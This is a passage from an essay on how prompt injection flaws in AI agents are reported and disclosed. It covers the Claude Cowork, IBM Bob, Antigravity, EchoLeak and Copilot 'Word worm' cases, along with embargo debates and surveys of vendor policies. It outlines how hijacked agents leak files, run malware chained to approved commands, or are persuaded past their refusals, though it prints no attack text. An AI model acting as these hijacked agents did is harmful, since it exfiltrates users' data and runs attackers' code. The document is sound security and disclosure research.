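Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send data only to approved sites, but these included Anthropic's own file storage service, so a hijacked agent could upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. According to Breached.Company's *The Lethal Trifecta Strikes*, Rehberger had reported this route on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic acknowledged it but had not fixed it when it launched Cowork on 13 January 2026. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Cowork within two days of the launch. The launch came 80 days after Rehberger's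 report, within the usual 90-day limit, but Anthropic had released a new product with a flaw it knew about, to people less likely to understand the risk. It advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to sensitive files.

### Attacks that work only some of the time

A language model may respond differently each time it receives the same text, so a real prompt injection can fail when a triager tests it. A triager who follows a report's instructions and sees nothing happen will often conclude that there is no flaw, which is reasonable for most software but not for language models.

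If an attack succeeds in a share p of attempts and the triager tries it n times, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an attack that works one time in five, a triager who tries it three times has about a 51% chance (0.8³) of never seeing it work. If the attack works one time in a hundred, the triager needs 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

An attacker who sends the same hostile email to 10,000 users of an assistant can expect about 100 thefts if 1% of the attempts succeed. This is why Willison says that stopping 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in security.

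The calculation also assumes that the triager and the finder are testing the same system. Their settings or stored memories may differ, or the triager may have a newer version of the model. If the company updates its model between the report and the test, the attack could stop working for a while even though the flaw remains.

Rehberger's work on Antigravity shows how much effort a reliable demonstration can take. The models would start a harmless program such as a calculator, but often refused to download and run a stranger's script. He needed several tricks to get both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do it. He doesn't regard such refusals as a security boundary, because they depend on the model, which an attacker can persuade to comply. He made reliable versions of all the attacks he reported and recorded videos of them, but left the text of the attacks out of his article. Researchers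 who do less may not be believed, but a reliable attack is also more dangerous if it leaks.

Triagers can avoid some of this difficulty by testing the leak separately from the injection. Whether a document fools the model depends partly on chance, but OpenAI's log viewer handles a picture from an unknown server the same way every time. A triager could test this by putting a harmless picture reference into a test conversation and opening the log. The same approach would have worked for Notion's premature edits. It doesn't work when the harm depends entirely on the model's choice, such as whether to run a particular command. In those cases the finder should say how many attempts succeeded and with which model and settings, and the triager has to try more than a few times.

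None of PromptArmor's reports was officially closed because the finding could not be reproduced, although Bugcrowd asked for reproducible steps. GitHub, however, told Guan at first that it could not reproduce his finding.

### The report IBM could not find

In January 2026 PromptArmor published a flaw in Bob, an IBM coding agent then in closed beta. *IBM AI ('Bob') Downloads and Executes Malware* describes how text in a project's introductory file made Bob ask repeatedly for permission to run a harmless command. If the user got tired of this and chose "always allow", Bob would also run a harmful command attached to the harmless one, because its check recognised only the harmless command.

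IBM had warned in its documentation that approving commands automatically was high risk, and it recommended using a list of approved commands. The user in the demonstration had approved only one harmless command, but Bob ran commands that weren't on the list. The attack therefore didn't depend on the broad permission that TechRadar, in *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware*, thought users were unlikely to grant.

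Breached.Company reports that IBM said it could find no record of anyone notifying it directly about the prompt injection vulnerability in IBM Bob. Apostol (2026), in *IBM Bob Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, wrote that IBM had "allegedly" been notified, but gave no source. PromptArmor mentions no private report in its own account, and says it chose to publish so that users would know the risks before the full release. PromptArmor probably never sent IBM a report, in which case IBM didn't miss one.

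IBM could still have missed a message. It asks researchers to use a disclosure programme run by its product security team, and asks customers to contact technical support. Someone testing a beta version might reasonably do either. IBM has also mishandled a report about ordinary software. SoftwareReviews' *IBM Zero Day Vulnerabilities Leave Enterprises Open to Remote Execution Attacks* describes how IBM rejected a report from a researcher named Ribeiro and, after Ribeiro published, called the rejection a process error and promised a patch.

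PromptArmor could have given IBM time to respond and still warned users before the full release. IBM (2026) released Bob on 28 April, 111 days after PromptArmor's article. If PromptArmor had instead reported the flaw privately on the day it published, a standard 90-day deadline would have expired three weeks before the release. But PromptArmor could not have known the release date, and beta testers would have been unaware of the danger for those 90 days.

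### Whether publication gets flaws fixed

| Finding | Private report | What went wrong | Published | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | nothing | September 2025 | early August 2025 |
| Antigravity settings file | 19 November 2025 | called both intended and known | 25 November 2025 | under review on 25 November 2025 |
| Antigravity browser agent | none | finder assumed Google knew | November 2025 | not stated |
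| OpenAI log viewer | 17 November 2025 | lost in triage | by 22 January 2026 | under way on 22 January 2026 |
| Superhuman | 5 December 2025 | nothing | 12 January 2026 | 8 December 2025 to 11 January 2026 |
| Notion AI | 24 December 2025 | lost in triage | 7 January 2026 | 7 January 2026 |
| IBM Bob | none described | no record of a report | 7 January 2026 | not stated |
| Codex | 21 April 2026 | nothing | 21 May 2026 | by 21 May 2026 |
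| ChatGPT for Google Sheets | date not given | missed by OpenAI | May 2026 | feature removed after publication |

Publication clearly prompted Notion to act, and almost as clearly prompted action on the log viewer and ChatGPT for Google Sheets. In all three cases, the company said its security staff had not known about the report, and they acted as soon as they learned of it. The articles seem to have helped mainly by alerting people who could fix the flaws. A direct email to the right engineer might have done the same without revealing the flaw to attackers.

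Publication had less effect on companies that had already considered a flaw, or should have. Rehberger's articles about Windsurf had been public for about three months when Google shipped the same flaws in Antigravity. Google also reopened Mindgard's report four days before Mindgard published its article, so Mindgard's objection was enough to get the report reopened. The article may have sped up Google's decision to pass the flaw to the product team, which Google announced within hours of publication.

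In the Superhuman, Codex and ShadowLeak cases, companies also fixed the leaks before anyone published them. This doesn't prove that they would have done so without the prospect of publication, because every company that receives a report from PromptArmor or Radware knows that an article will probably follow.

These articles also had unusually large audiences. The one on Bob reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and those on Notion and the log viewer reached fourth and fifth. A researcher with no following could publish an equally good finding and get no response.

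### Why the published cases are mostly conflicts

PromptArmor's article on Superhuman says in one sentence that the firm also reported phishing risks and a one-click leak in Coda, another product in the same group, and that Superhuman's team acted on them. There is no article about Coda. Researchers have more reason to write about a rejected report than about a flaw the company quietly fixed, because they have a grievance to air and a risk to warn people about.

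Even a moderate preference for writing up conflicts can make mishandled reports look much more common than they are. In an invented example, companies handle 80 of 100 valid reports well and 20 badly. If researchers write up one in ten of the good cases and eight in ten of the bad ones, readers will see eight successes and 16 failures. Two thirds of the published cases will be failures, although companies mishandled only a fifth of the reports. Nobody has published the real numbers.

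Some failures also stay hidden, because a researcher whose report is marked not applicable may believe the triager or not have time to argue. PromptArmor answered every question from Bugcrowd and then wrote an article, which is more than most people would do for a closed report. It had a commercial reason to persist, because it sells companies protection against flaws in third-party AI products.

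The cases are therefore good evidence of how reports fail, but not of how often they do. Bugcrowd, HackerOne and their clients could measure part of the problem by counting the reports they closed and later reopened, though that count would leave out valid reports that nobody asked them to reconsider.

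## Whether prompt injection should be reported privately like other flaws

Microsoft and Google applied different ideas of what counts as a vulnerability when Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE and Google closed a report on Antigravity as intended behaviour. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the company can fix a reported flaw and that secrecy protects users until it does. Both assumptions are doubtful for prompt injection, and security researchers disagree about what to do instead.

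### What exactly is the flaw?

Many researchers judge prompt injection by its outcome. In their view, if a hostile email can make an assistant send private data to a stranger, the product has a vulnerability, whatever the mechanism. The finder should report it privately, and the company should fix it, publish an advisory and assign a CVE. Aim Labs treated EchoLeak this way, holding back its research until Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2025).

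The bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker makes this view more precise in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (2025). He estimates that in about 95% of cases the injection only delivers the attack, and the real flaw is what the application lets the model do next. The figure is a rough guess, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. An email assistant might leak data by loading a picture, sending a message or requesting a web page. Each has its own fix, and none requires a model that resists every injection. In Rehberger's similar "AI Kill Chain", which Willison describes, an injection confuses the model, which then calls a tool automatically.

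Several company policies instead don't count one more successful prompt as a vulnerability, because language models are known to be susceptible to injection and nobody has a discrete fix. Google at first accepted reports of injections that victims couldn't see and that changed their accounts (Google, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* list the same attacks as in scope and exclude jailbreaks in a user's own session, which have a separate reporting channel. But SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI programme Google launched in October 2025 left prompt injections out of scope, though Google still encouraged people to report them. Google later paid Guan for stealing keys through an injection, so the exclusion apparently doesn't cover every attack that begins with one.

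Microsoft and GitHub have rejected reports on related grounds. According to the security company TecnetOne, Microsoft rejected four Copilot reports from the engineer John Russell because they didn't meet its criteria for a vulnerability. One concerned injections that revealed the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor didn't consider the problem a security issue because it thought a setting for marking projects as trusted should cover it.

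There is good evidence that AI agents in general are susceptible to prompt injection. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* cites an analysis of 78 studies in which every coding agent tested was vulnerable, and attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. This supports the claim that another successful prompt is no surprise, but it doesn't follow that a leak that begins with a prompt can't be fixed.

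The security researcher Michael Bargury agrees that injection can't be fixed and concludes that researchers should publish more. He had demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, and a Microsoft manager said then that the company was working with him on them (Fortune, 2024). In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury (2025) argues roughly that blocking one prompt does little because another will turn up, often the same day, so calling the flaw "fixed" gives users a false sense of safety. In his view, the real issue is how much power the company has given the agent, a design choice that users have to live with. He argues that users can't judge that choice without vivid examples of what can go wrong, and that companies won't hold back risky features without public scrutiny. He therefore wants researchers to treat successful prompts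 like malware samples and share them openly as soon as possible. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a company can correct.

The three views give different advice in three typical cases.

| Case | Judge by outcome | Treat injection as a known limitation | Bargury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new wording defeats a filter | report privately if it leads to harm | not a vulnerability | publish at once |
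| Nothing restricts outgoing links | report privately; fix, advisory and CVE | companies differ | report privately |
| The agent's advertised function is the risk | report each demonstrated theft privately | the user accepts the risk | demonstrate it publicly |

### When an early warning helps

Publishing a flaw before a fix exists alerts some attackers to it but also lets some users protect themselves. Suppose attackers hit r users a month while the flaw is secret, and would hit R a month after publication if nobody took precautions. If a share s of users protect themselves, the monthly number of victims after publication is (1 − s)R, which is lower than r only if s is greater than 1 − r/R. If publication would triple the attacks, more than two thirds of users have to protect themselves for the number of victims to fall. If nobody is exploiting the flaw yet, r is zero and publishing early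 can't reduce the immediate harm.

Nobody has measured r or R for an AI assistant. The calculation also leaves out two benefits of publication: pressure on a slow company and a warning to other companies with the same flaw. Still, it helps explain why no single rule suits all three cases.

### A new wording that defeats a filter

Customers can't retrain a hosted model, so usually only the company can respond to a new prompt injection wording. A private report has some value because the company can add the wording to its tests or training data. But if Bargury is right about how quickly replacements appear, keeping one wording secret protects users only slightly. A CVE entry would also contain little, because the weakness may remain in every later version.

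Bargury's comparison with malware is less convincing. Security companies mostly share malware that criminals are already using, whereas a researcher's new prompt may be unknown to attackers. As Bargury acknowledges, the companies often share only a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a file and can't infect anything. A hash of a prompt would be almost useless because changing one word changes the hash, so researchers would have to publish the prompt itself, which is a working attack.

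There is less reason to keep prompt injections private when they are already in circulation. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies had hidden them in "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember a business as a trusted source or recommend it first. Free tools had made the technique very easy to use, so publishing examples would teach attackers little and could help other companies recognise the pattern.

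Some people think publishing successful prompts is harmful because injection has no fix. The security writer Daniel Miessler quotes one person who holds that it makes things "considerably worse". He replies in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* that partial defences exist and that defenders benefit from knowing how real attacks work. That is a good reason to publish the method, but a weaker reason to publish the exact text, which an attacker can copy. Rehberger made the same distinction when he published his url_safe bypass without the injection text.

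A filter can also have an ordinary software flaw. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter by writing links in a second notation that the filter missed. Microsoft could add that notation to the filter, so the finder had good reason to report the flaw privately. When a prompt merely gets a model to ignore its rules, the company has much less to fix.

### A missing restriction on outgoing links

In May 2026 another Microsoft product leaked data through pictures. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that the agent could email its own user without asking for approval, and that these emails could load pictures from outside sites when opened. A hijacked agent could use this to leak download links for the user's OneDrive files, some of which worked without a login.

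Microsoft could stop the leak by blocking external images or requiring approval for these messages. Users could do very little, because the message came from their own assistant. Publishing first would have helped attackers more than users unless the attack was already common. Both the outcome view and Bargury's therefore support a private report here. A company that regards prompt injection as a known limitation can agree, as long as it treats the leak as a separate issue.

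Triagers don't always make that distinction. Thacker complains that some programme managers mark reports as duplicates because they all mention prompt injection, even when they need different fixes. Requiring approval for outgoing email, for example, doesn't fix a flaw that involves pictures. Thacker advises researchers to put the harm in the title, such as "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent", which makes it easier for a triager to see what the company can fix.

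Secrecy can still leave other companies unaware of flaws in their own products. Aim's Adir Gruss told Fortune that EchoLeak's basic problem might also affect other companies' agents, and Aim hoped that publication would make those companies "wake up". They had no public warning between January and June 2025. Aim could have contacted them privately, but Whisper Leak showed that such messages can go unanswered. The main reason for secrecy is gone once a fix exists, so the lack of a complete cure for injection is a weak reason for not issuing any CVE for Guan's findings.

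### An agent whose function is the risk

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life, according to Krebs on Security (2026). It can manage an inbox, run programs, browse the web and connect to chat apps, and it acts without waiting for a request. A user who grants all of this deliberately combines the three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

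Bargury's argument is strongest for such an agent. Its developers would learn almost nothing new from a private report that a hostile email might hijack it. They can offer narrower permissions, but requiring approval for every step would make it a different product. Users can act at once by not connecting their email, and employers can forbid the agent on work computers. A public demonstration probably adds few attacks, because attackers can already see the opportunity from the product's description. It would be worthwhile even if only a small share of users took precautions.

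An agent can be risky even if it can't send anything out. Thacker describes an AI that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can get text into the logs might persuade it to ignore a break-in. The only reliable fix would be for a person to check every decision, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. Thacker counts the injection itself as the vulnerability here. So a test for vulnerabilities should cover other kinds of harm as well as leaks of private data.

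But a company can describe fixable flaws as inherent risks. One way to check is to ask what users would lose if the company fixed the flaw. Users would have lost almost nothing if Google had removed the unsafe site from Antigravity's default list, so that flaw deserved a private report even though Google had listed data theft as a known issue.

Private reporting can hide a design fault too. If a company repairs ten leaks separately and announces ten fixes, its customers may not notice that the same design keeps producing them. Microsoft's list of trusted sites, for example, led to both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Bargury is right that the word "fixed" can mislead, but researchers can keep reporting flaws privately and publish the general weakness after each repair.

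### Getting used to unsafe designs

Rehberger thinks a run of good luck makes the problem worse. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) summarises his essay, which borrows a concept from Diane Vaughan, who studied how organisations come to accept departures from their own safety rules. People have partly blamed this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In Rehberger's version, a company lets an unreliable model take important actions, and most of the time nothing bad happens. The company then becomes less careful or stops requiring human approval because "it worked last time". He writes that such organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

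An agent's record in ordinary use is very weak evidence of how it will behave under attack, because an attacker chooses the input that makes it fail. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a theft. If future tasks resemble those, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk per task is below about 0.3%, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. The estimate doesn't apply to inputs chosen by an attacker.

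This bears on private reporting because when a company fixes a flaw before anyone exploits it, the record stays free of disasters. Willison wonders whether anyone will care about prompt injection until it causes a headline-grabbing loss. Anthropic released Cowork with a file-theft route it already knew about, which fits Rehberger's concern. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak although it knew of no victims, and OpenAI built an elaborate defence against links that leak data without any publicly known large-scale theft. Complacency is a real risk, but researchers' demonstrations can evidently prompt companies to act without a disaster in some cases. Rehberger reports flaws privately and then publishes the details, which gives companies a warning they can't easily keep quiet.

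### Deadlines for flaws without a known repair

A disclosure deadline achieves less when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. In March 2026 the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy told Microsoft that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which could then infect the next document. According to *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026), Microsoft made two fixes, but neither removed the underlying flaw.

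Måløy published on 28 July, well after a standard 90-day deadline would have expired. He described the mechanism and withheld the exact text. Waiting longer might have produced a third partial fix, but there was no reason to expect a complete one. People who used Copilot to edit financial reports could check the numbers once they knew about the problem.

Even for a flaw like this, a deadline can determine when users get a warning. By that date the company could say what it has changed, which attacks still work and which features to avoid. The Zero Day Initiative does something similar when it publishes limited advisories for flaws that vendors haven't fixed. The Linux kernel's rules would work badly for prompt injection. *Security bugs*, part of the kernel's documentation, allows a delay of seven days, or exceptionally 14, counted from the start of the release process. That process begins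 only once developers have a robust fix, which they might never have for prompt injection. Under the same rules, anything developers can't reproduce isn't a security bug, which would exclude some attacks that work only occasionally.

### Whether AI has shortened the useful life of an embargo

An embargo, the period in which the finder and the company keep a flaw secret, protects users only until attackers find the flaw themselves. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the open-source cloud software OpenStack, asked on a security mailing list whether embargoes still made sense for flaws found with language models. Stanley reasoned that if one person's model could find a flaw, somebody else's probably could too. OpenStack also had more reports than it could easily manage in private, and Stanley described its processes as "bursting at the seams" (*Coordinated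 Disclosure in the LLM Age*, 2026).

Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel maintainer, had already begun to abandon embargoes. In the same discussion, Tarreau (2026) argued that users stay exposed for as long as developers wait, because anyone might find the same problem. Tarreau now releases fixes promptly and leaves unnecessary details out of the accompanying notes. Coopersmith (2026) pointed to maintainers of three DNS servers, the programs that look up internet addresses, who seemed to agree.

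Dahlman (2026) objected that the cost of discovery matters. A flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer is probably easy to rediscover, but one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find may not be. Dahlman also pointed out that AI was helping people find flaws more than fix them. Ending the embargo wouldn't produce a patch any sooner, and it would interrupt developers with emergencies. ROI AI (2026), a firm that had reported a dozen issues to OpenStack, thought people were exaggerating the number of duplicates. OpenStack had made one of the firm's serious reports public, and the firm said it would not have sent the report if it had expected that.

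Under the Linux kernel's rules, people must now treat any bug they found with AI as public, but must keep back the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, unless maintainers ask for it. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", as Tom's Hardware reported. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, thought this was "only 99.9% true", because luck and a skilled user still matter, but had seen up to three reports of the same bug within two days. Peter Zijlstra had suggested a looser rule that would allow people to publish code that merely causes a crash but keep full exploits private, and Torvalds (2026) liked it. Even people who had given up on embargoes wanted to withhold working attacks, whereas Bargury would share them for prompt injections.

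A simple model shows how much rediscovery matters. Suppose other people find the same flaw at random times, on average one every d days. The chance that at least one finds it during an embargo of T days is 1 − e^(−T/d). With one finder every 200 days, that chance is 36% for a 90-day embargo and 14% for a 30-day one. With one every 30 days, the chances are 95% and 63%. These rates are invented, and not every finder is hostile, but if AI does speed up discovery this much, someone else will usually find the flaw before a 90-day embargo ends.

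In November 2026 two of the most prominent reporters of flaws shortened their deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year, and that attackers could now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for installing updates. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that it will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

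Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The change applies to reports from January 2027, and Anthropic's reason was that AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*). OpenAI kept a more gradual approach, with a five-stage October plan that lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*).

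Most of this debate concerns bugs in code that outsiders can inspect. ChatGPT and Copilot run on their makers' servers, so attackers usually can't scan the source code or study a patch. But they can use a model to try thousands of wordings, and people rediscovered these leaks even without that help. Samoilenko and Rehberger, for example, found the ChatGPT picture leak within days of each other in 2023. A company that can update its own servers also has less need for a long embargo than one whose customers must install a patch.

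A shorter deadline would still have been uncomfortable for the AI companies. Under a 30-day limit, EchoLeak would have become public by early March 2025, about two months or more before Microsoft finished fixing it. Some customers could have set Copilot to ignore outside email, but the rest would have faced attackers who knew the method. Anthropic's new deadline doesn't settle how fast AI companies should fix their own assistants. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, it covers flaws that Anthropic reports to others, not those that outside researchers report to Anthropic.

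## What surveys of reporting policies found

Most of the cases so far come from researchers' own accounts, which favour disputes. Reporting policies are less open to this bias because a company's policy is public whether or not anyone has argued with the company. Outsiders can therefore collect hundreds of policies and count what they contain. One team read the policies of 264 AI companies. Another compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, then built a form meant to connect them.

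### Choosing and coding the companies

For *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) chose companies from nine lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. They used these lists instead of companies' own descriptions because many firms advertise AI that they barely use. Merging duplicates left 264 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Apple, DeepSeek and Huawei. The sample mostly leaves out smaller firms that add another company's model to an ordinary product. The researchers' preliminary look at such firms suggested that their policies had not begun to address AI flaws, so the survey probably makes the wider industry look better than it is.

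The team checked bug bounty platforms, the standard file where websites list a security contact, search engines and each company's own site for a reporting policy. It found no reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Some of these may have a channel that the team missed, but a researcher with an urgent finding would probably have missed it too. 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 companies gave only an email address or similar contact.

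That left 168 policies, which the researchers divided into 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and safe harbor. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI risks. The team took 422 passages from those companies' policies and labelled each by subject. To test the labels, two of the researchers separately coded the same 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816. If chance alone would have produced agreement on 20% of the passages, they agreed on about 85%. The labels are therefore probably reliable, but this check didn't cover the dates of policy changes, where the paper is weakest.

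Companies that build their own models did better than the rest. Of these, 48% mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no reporting channel. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel, though many of those products are harder for outsiders to access than a public chatbot.

Policies that mention AI were also more likely to include other commitments. Safe harbor clauses, in which a company promises not to take legal action against good-faith testers, appeared in 67% of them and 18% of the others. Commitments on how quickly the company would respond appeared in 65% of policies that mention AI and 31% of the rest. This is probably because companies with experienced security teams write detailed policies on everything. About 32 of the 48 policies that mention AI and 22 of the other 120 had safe harbor clauses, so only about one in five of the 264 companies promised not to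 take legal action.

### What companies accept and what they exclude

The researchers counted how often a policy placed each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
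| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept a flaw when they defined it by the damage, such as access to somebody else's data. This is close to Thacker's view that prompt injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered. The categories also overlap, because a hostile email that makes an assistant leak a mailbox is both a prompt injection and unauthorised access to data. A company might therefore accept a finding under one name and reject it under the other. Asana, which makes project management software, addresses this by considering prompt injection reports if the attack has a measurable effect on Asana's security, "not just manipulating the AI model".

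Piao and colleagues suspect that companies accept reports of model extraction so consistently because their own intellectual property is at risk. Jailbreaks threaten the company less directly. Google says it excludes them partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

These counts are small. The 14 mentions of prompt injection came from at most 14 companies, about 5% of the sample. The paper's 71% acceptance rate therefore describes only those few companies, and it would fall to 57% if two of them stopped accepting such reports. For nearly all the others, a researcher would have to guess from general rules about vulnerabilities whether the company accepts them.

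The reasons for exclusions resemble the replies researchers received in individual disputes. The most common reason was that the flaw had no demonstrable impact on security (eight instances), then that the model was behaving as expected (seven), that nobody could reproduce the finding consistently (five), and that the risk was low (four). In the individual disputes, Google had called Antigravity's behaviour intended, and GitHub had told Guan that it could not reproduce his attack. Meta's policy excludes findings that "cannot consistently be reproduced", a rule that is poorly suited to prompt injection.

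Companies justified only two of the exclusions by the lack of a fix. OpenAI, for instance, argued that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Ordinary software companies could have given nearly all the other reasons, but this one is the most specific to language models and has caused the most argument among researchers.

Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards covering AI flaws, 20 used the same pay scale for all flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its highest reward for a conventional one.

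### Supportive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues sorted all 264 companies into three groups, which they called proactive, silent and restrictive. The groups contain quite different cases.

| Group | Approach | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive (46) | encourage AI reports and explain what they want | 9 | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic |
| | add AI products or flaws to an existing policy | 29 | Amazon, Apple, Nvidia |
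| | send AI reports to a separate contact, without rewards | 8 | OpenAI, GitHub, Cohere |
| Silent (115) | have their own policy, with nothing about AI | 66 | Cursor |
| | use a bounty platform whose form offers AI categories | 49 | |
| Restrictive (103) | have no reporting channel | 96 | |
| | refuse reports about AI | 7 | Tripadvisor, Skroutz, Nubank |

"Restrictive" is a misleading name for a group in which 93% of the companies had no reporting channel. Only seven of the 264 companies refused AI reports outright, and one of those, the bank Nubank, described its exclusion as temporary. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent. The 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports make 53 whose policies mention AI, but the paper gives 48 elsewhere. Using 53 would raise the headline figure only from 18% to 20%.

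The separate contacts in the proactive group are useful but could also cause problems. The researchers wonder whether reports sent there go to data scientists, while ordinary security reports go to software engineers. If so, a report of a data leak that begins with an injected instruction could go to people who know how to retrain a model but don't control the page that displays its images.

A bigger limitation is that a policy doesn't show what a company does with a report. Cursor's policy contained nothing about AI, yet Cursor fixed the picture leak Rehberger reported within 29 days, and the survey notes that it patched another injection flaw. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the nine most encouraging companies, yet The Next Web reported that none of them had published an advisory for Guan's findings. GitHub is in the group that sends AI reports elsewhere, although its owner, Microsoft,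 has one of the most detailed policies in the survey.

These cases are few and mostly disputed, so they aren't a fair test of whether policies predict conduct. A better test would check each company's replies to a set of dated reports against its own policy, but outsiders would struggle to assemble such a set. According to Asana's page on Bugcrowd, the company accepts or rejects 75% of submissions within 10 days, but that figure covers reports of every kind. The same page forbids researchers to publish what they find, so the public has little way of knowing whether Asana handles prompt injection reports well.

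The survey is also partly out of date. It closed in August 2025, and OpenAI now accepts reports of third-party injections under a programme described in its *Safety Bug Bounty*.

### Whether policies followed research

For the companies that mentioned AI, the Edinburgh team also collected older versions of their policies, mostly from the Internet Archive and the bounty platforms' change logs. The team found 205 changes concerning AI between 2018 and 2025. Of these, 38% concerned what was in scope and 19% what was out of scope. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor declared its AI product ineligible. Three companies made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to its rewards.

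The team compared this history with 320 incidents involving companies in the sample and with 260 academic papers on AI security. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on news reports. The papers came from four leading security conferences between 2020 and 2024. The researchers also noted that academics were already asking in 2006 whether machine learning could be secure, and that public reports of AI incidents go back to 2012. The first academic model extraction attack appeared in 2016, seven years before Google and Microsoft became the first companies to put such attacks in scope.

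Prompt injection looks like an exception in the paper. Piao and colleagues write that Asana added its "Special note on prompt injection" in 2020 (March in one passage, June in another), only a year after academics had studied a related attack. Neither date is plausible, because Preamble made the earliest known report of the flaw in May 2022 and Willison named it that September.

The note is real, but Asana's page doesn't show when the company added it. The page lists reports that Asana accepted in February 2025, so the copy is much more recent than 2020. The researchers may have attached the date of an old version of the policy to a clause that Asana added later. They have published their data and collection script, so somebody could check.

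Removing the Asana date mostly helps the paper's main argument. Companies would then probably have first accepted reports of prompt injection in 2023, when Google began to take some, roughly four to 15 months after Willison named the flaw. The Asana date of 2020 would put the first acceptance two years before the flaw had a name. The delay would still be far shorter than the seven years for model extraction, but prompt injection would fit the general pattern, in which researchers describe an attack and companies later add it to their policies.

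Some delay is unavoidable, because a company can hardly list an attack that nobody has described. The comparison is also between the first paper or incident found anywhere and the first policy among about 50 companies, and the earliest event in a large collection will usually come before the earliest in a small one. Recent growth is also hard to compare. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 70% of the AI mentions in policies, 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers, but the papers span only five years, so even a steady output would put 40% of them in the last two.

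*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, the version the team presented at the 2026 USENIX Security conference, has a suitably cautious abstract, which claims only that companies' handling of AI flaws "may" lag behind research and real incidents. The title comes from Google's explanation for sending some reports to a separate channel.

Even if the research clearly came before the policy changes, that would be modest evidence that researchers caused them. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 could explain much of the growth in both research and policies, because it gave researchers a popular target and gave companies a reason to launch AI products, which their policies then had to cover. The change logs record what a company altered and when, but not why, so a new line about prompt injection could be a response to a published attack, a lawyer's advice or a product launch.

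The incidents also differed from the flaws that companies wanted to hear about. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of them, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such harmful content. This mismatch may not be due to neglect, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a data theft that leaves no trace, and companies can close a leak more easily than they can prevent every false statement. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies track harmful content through channels separate from bug bounties and share the data with outside researchers.

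### Twelve ways to report a flaw

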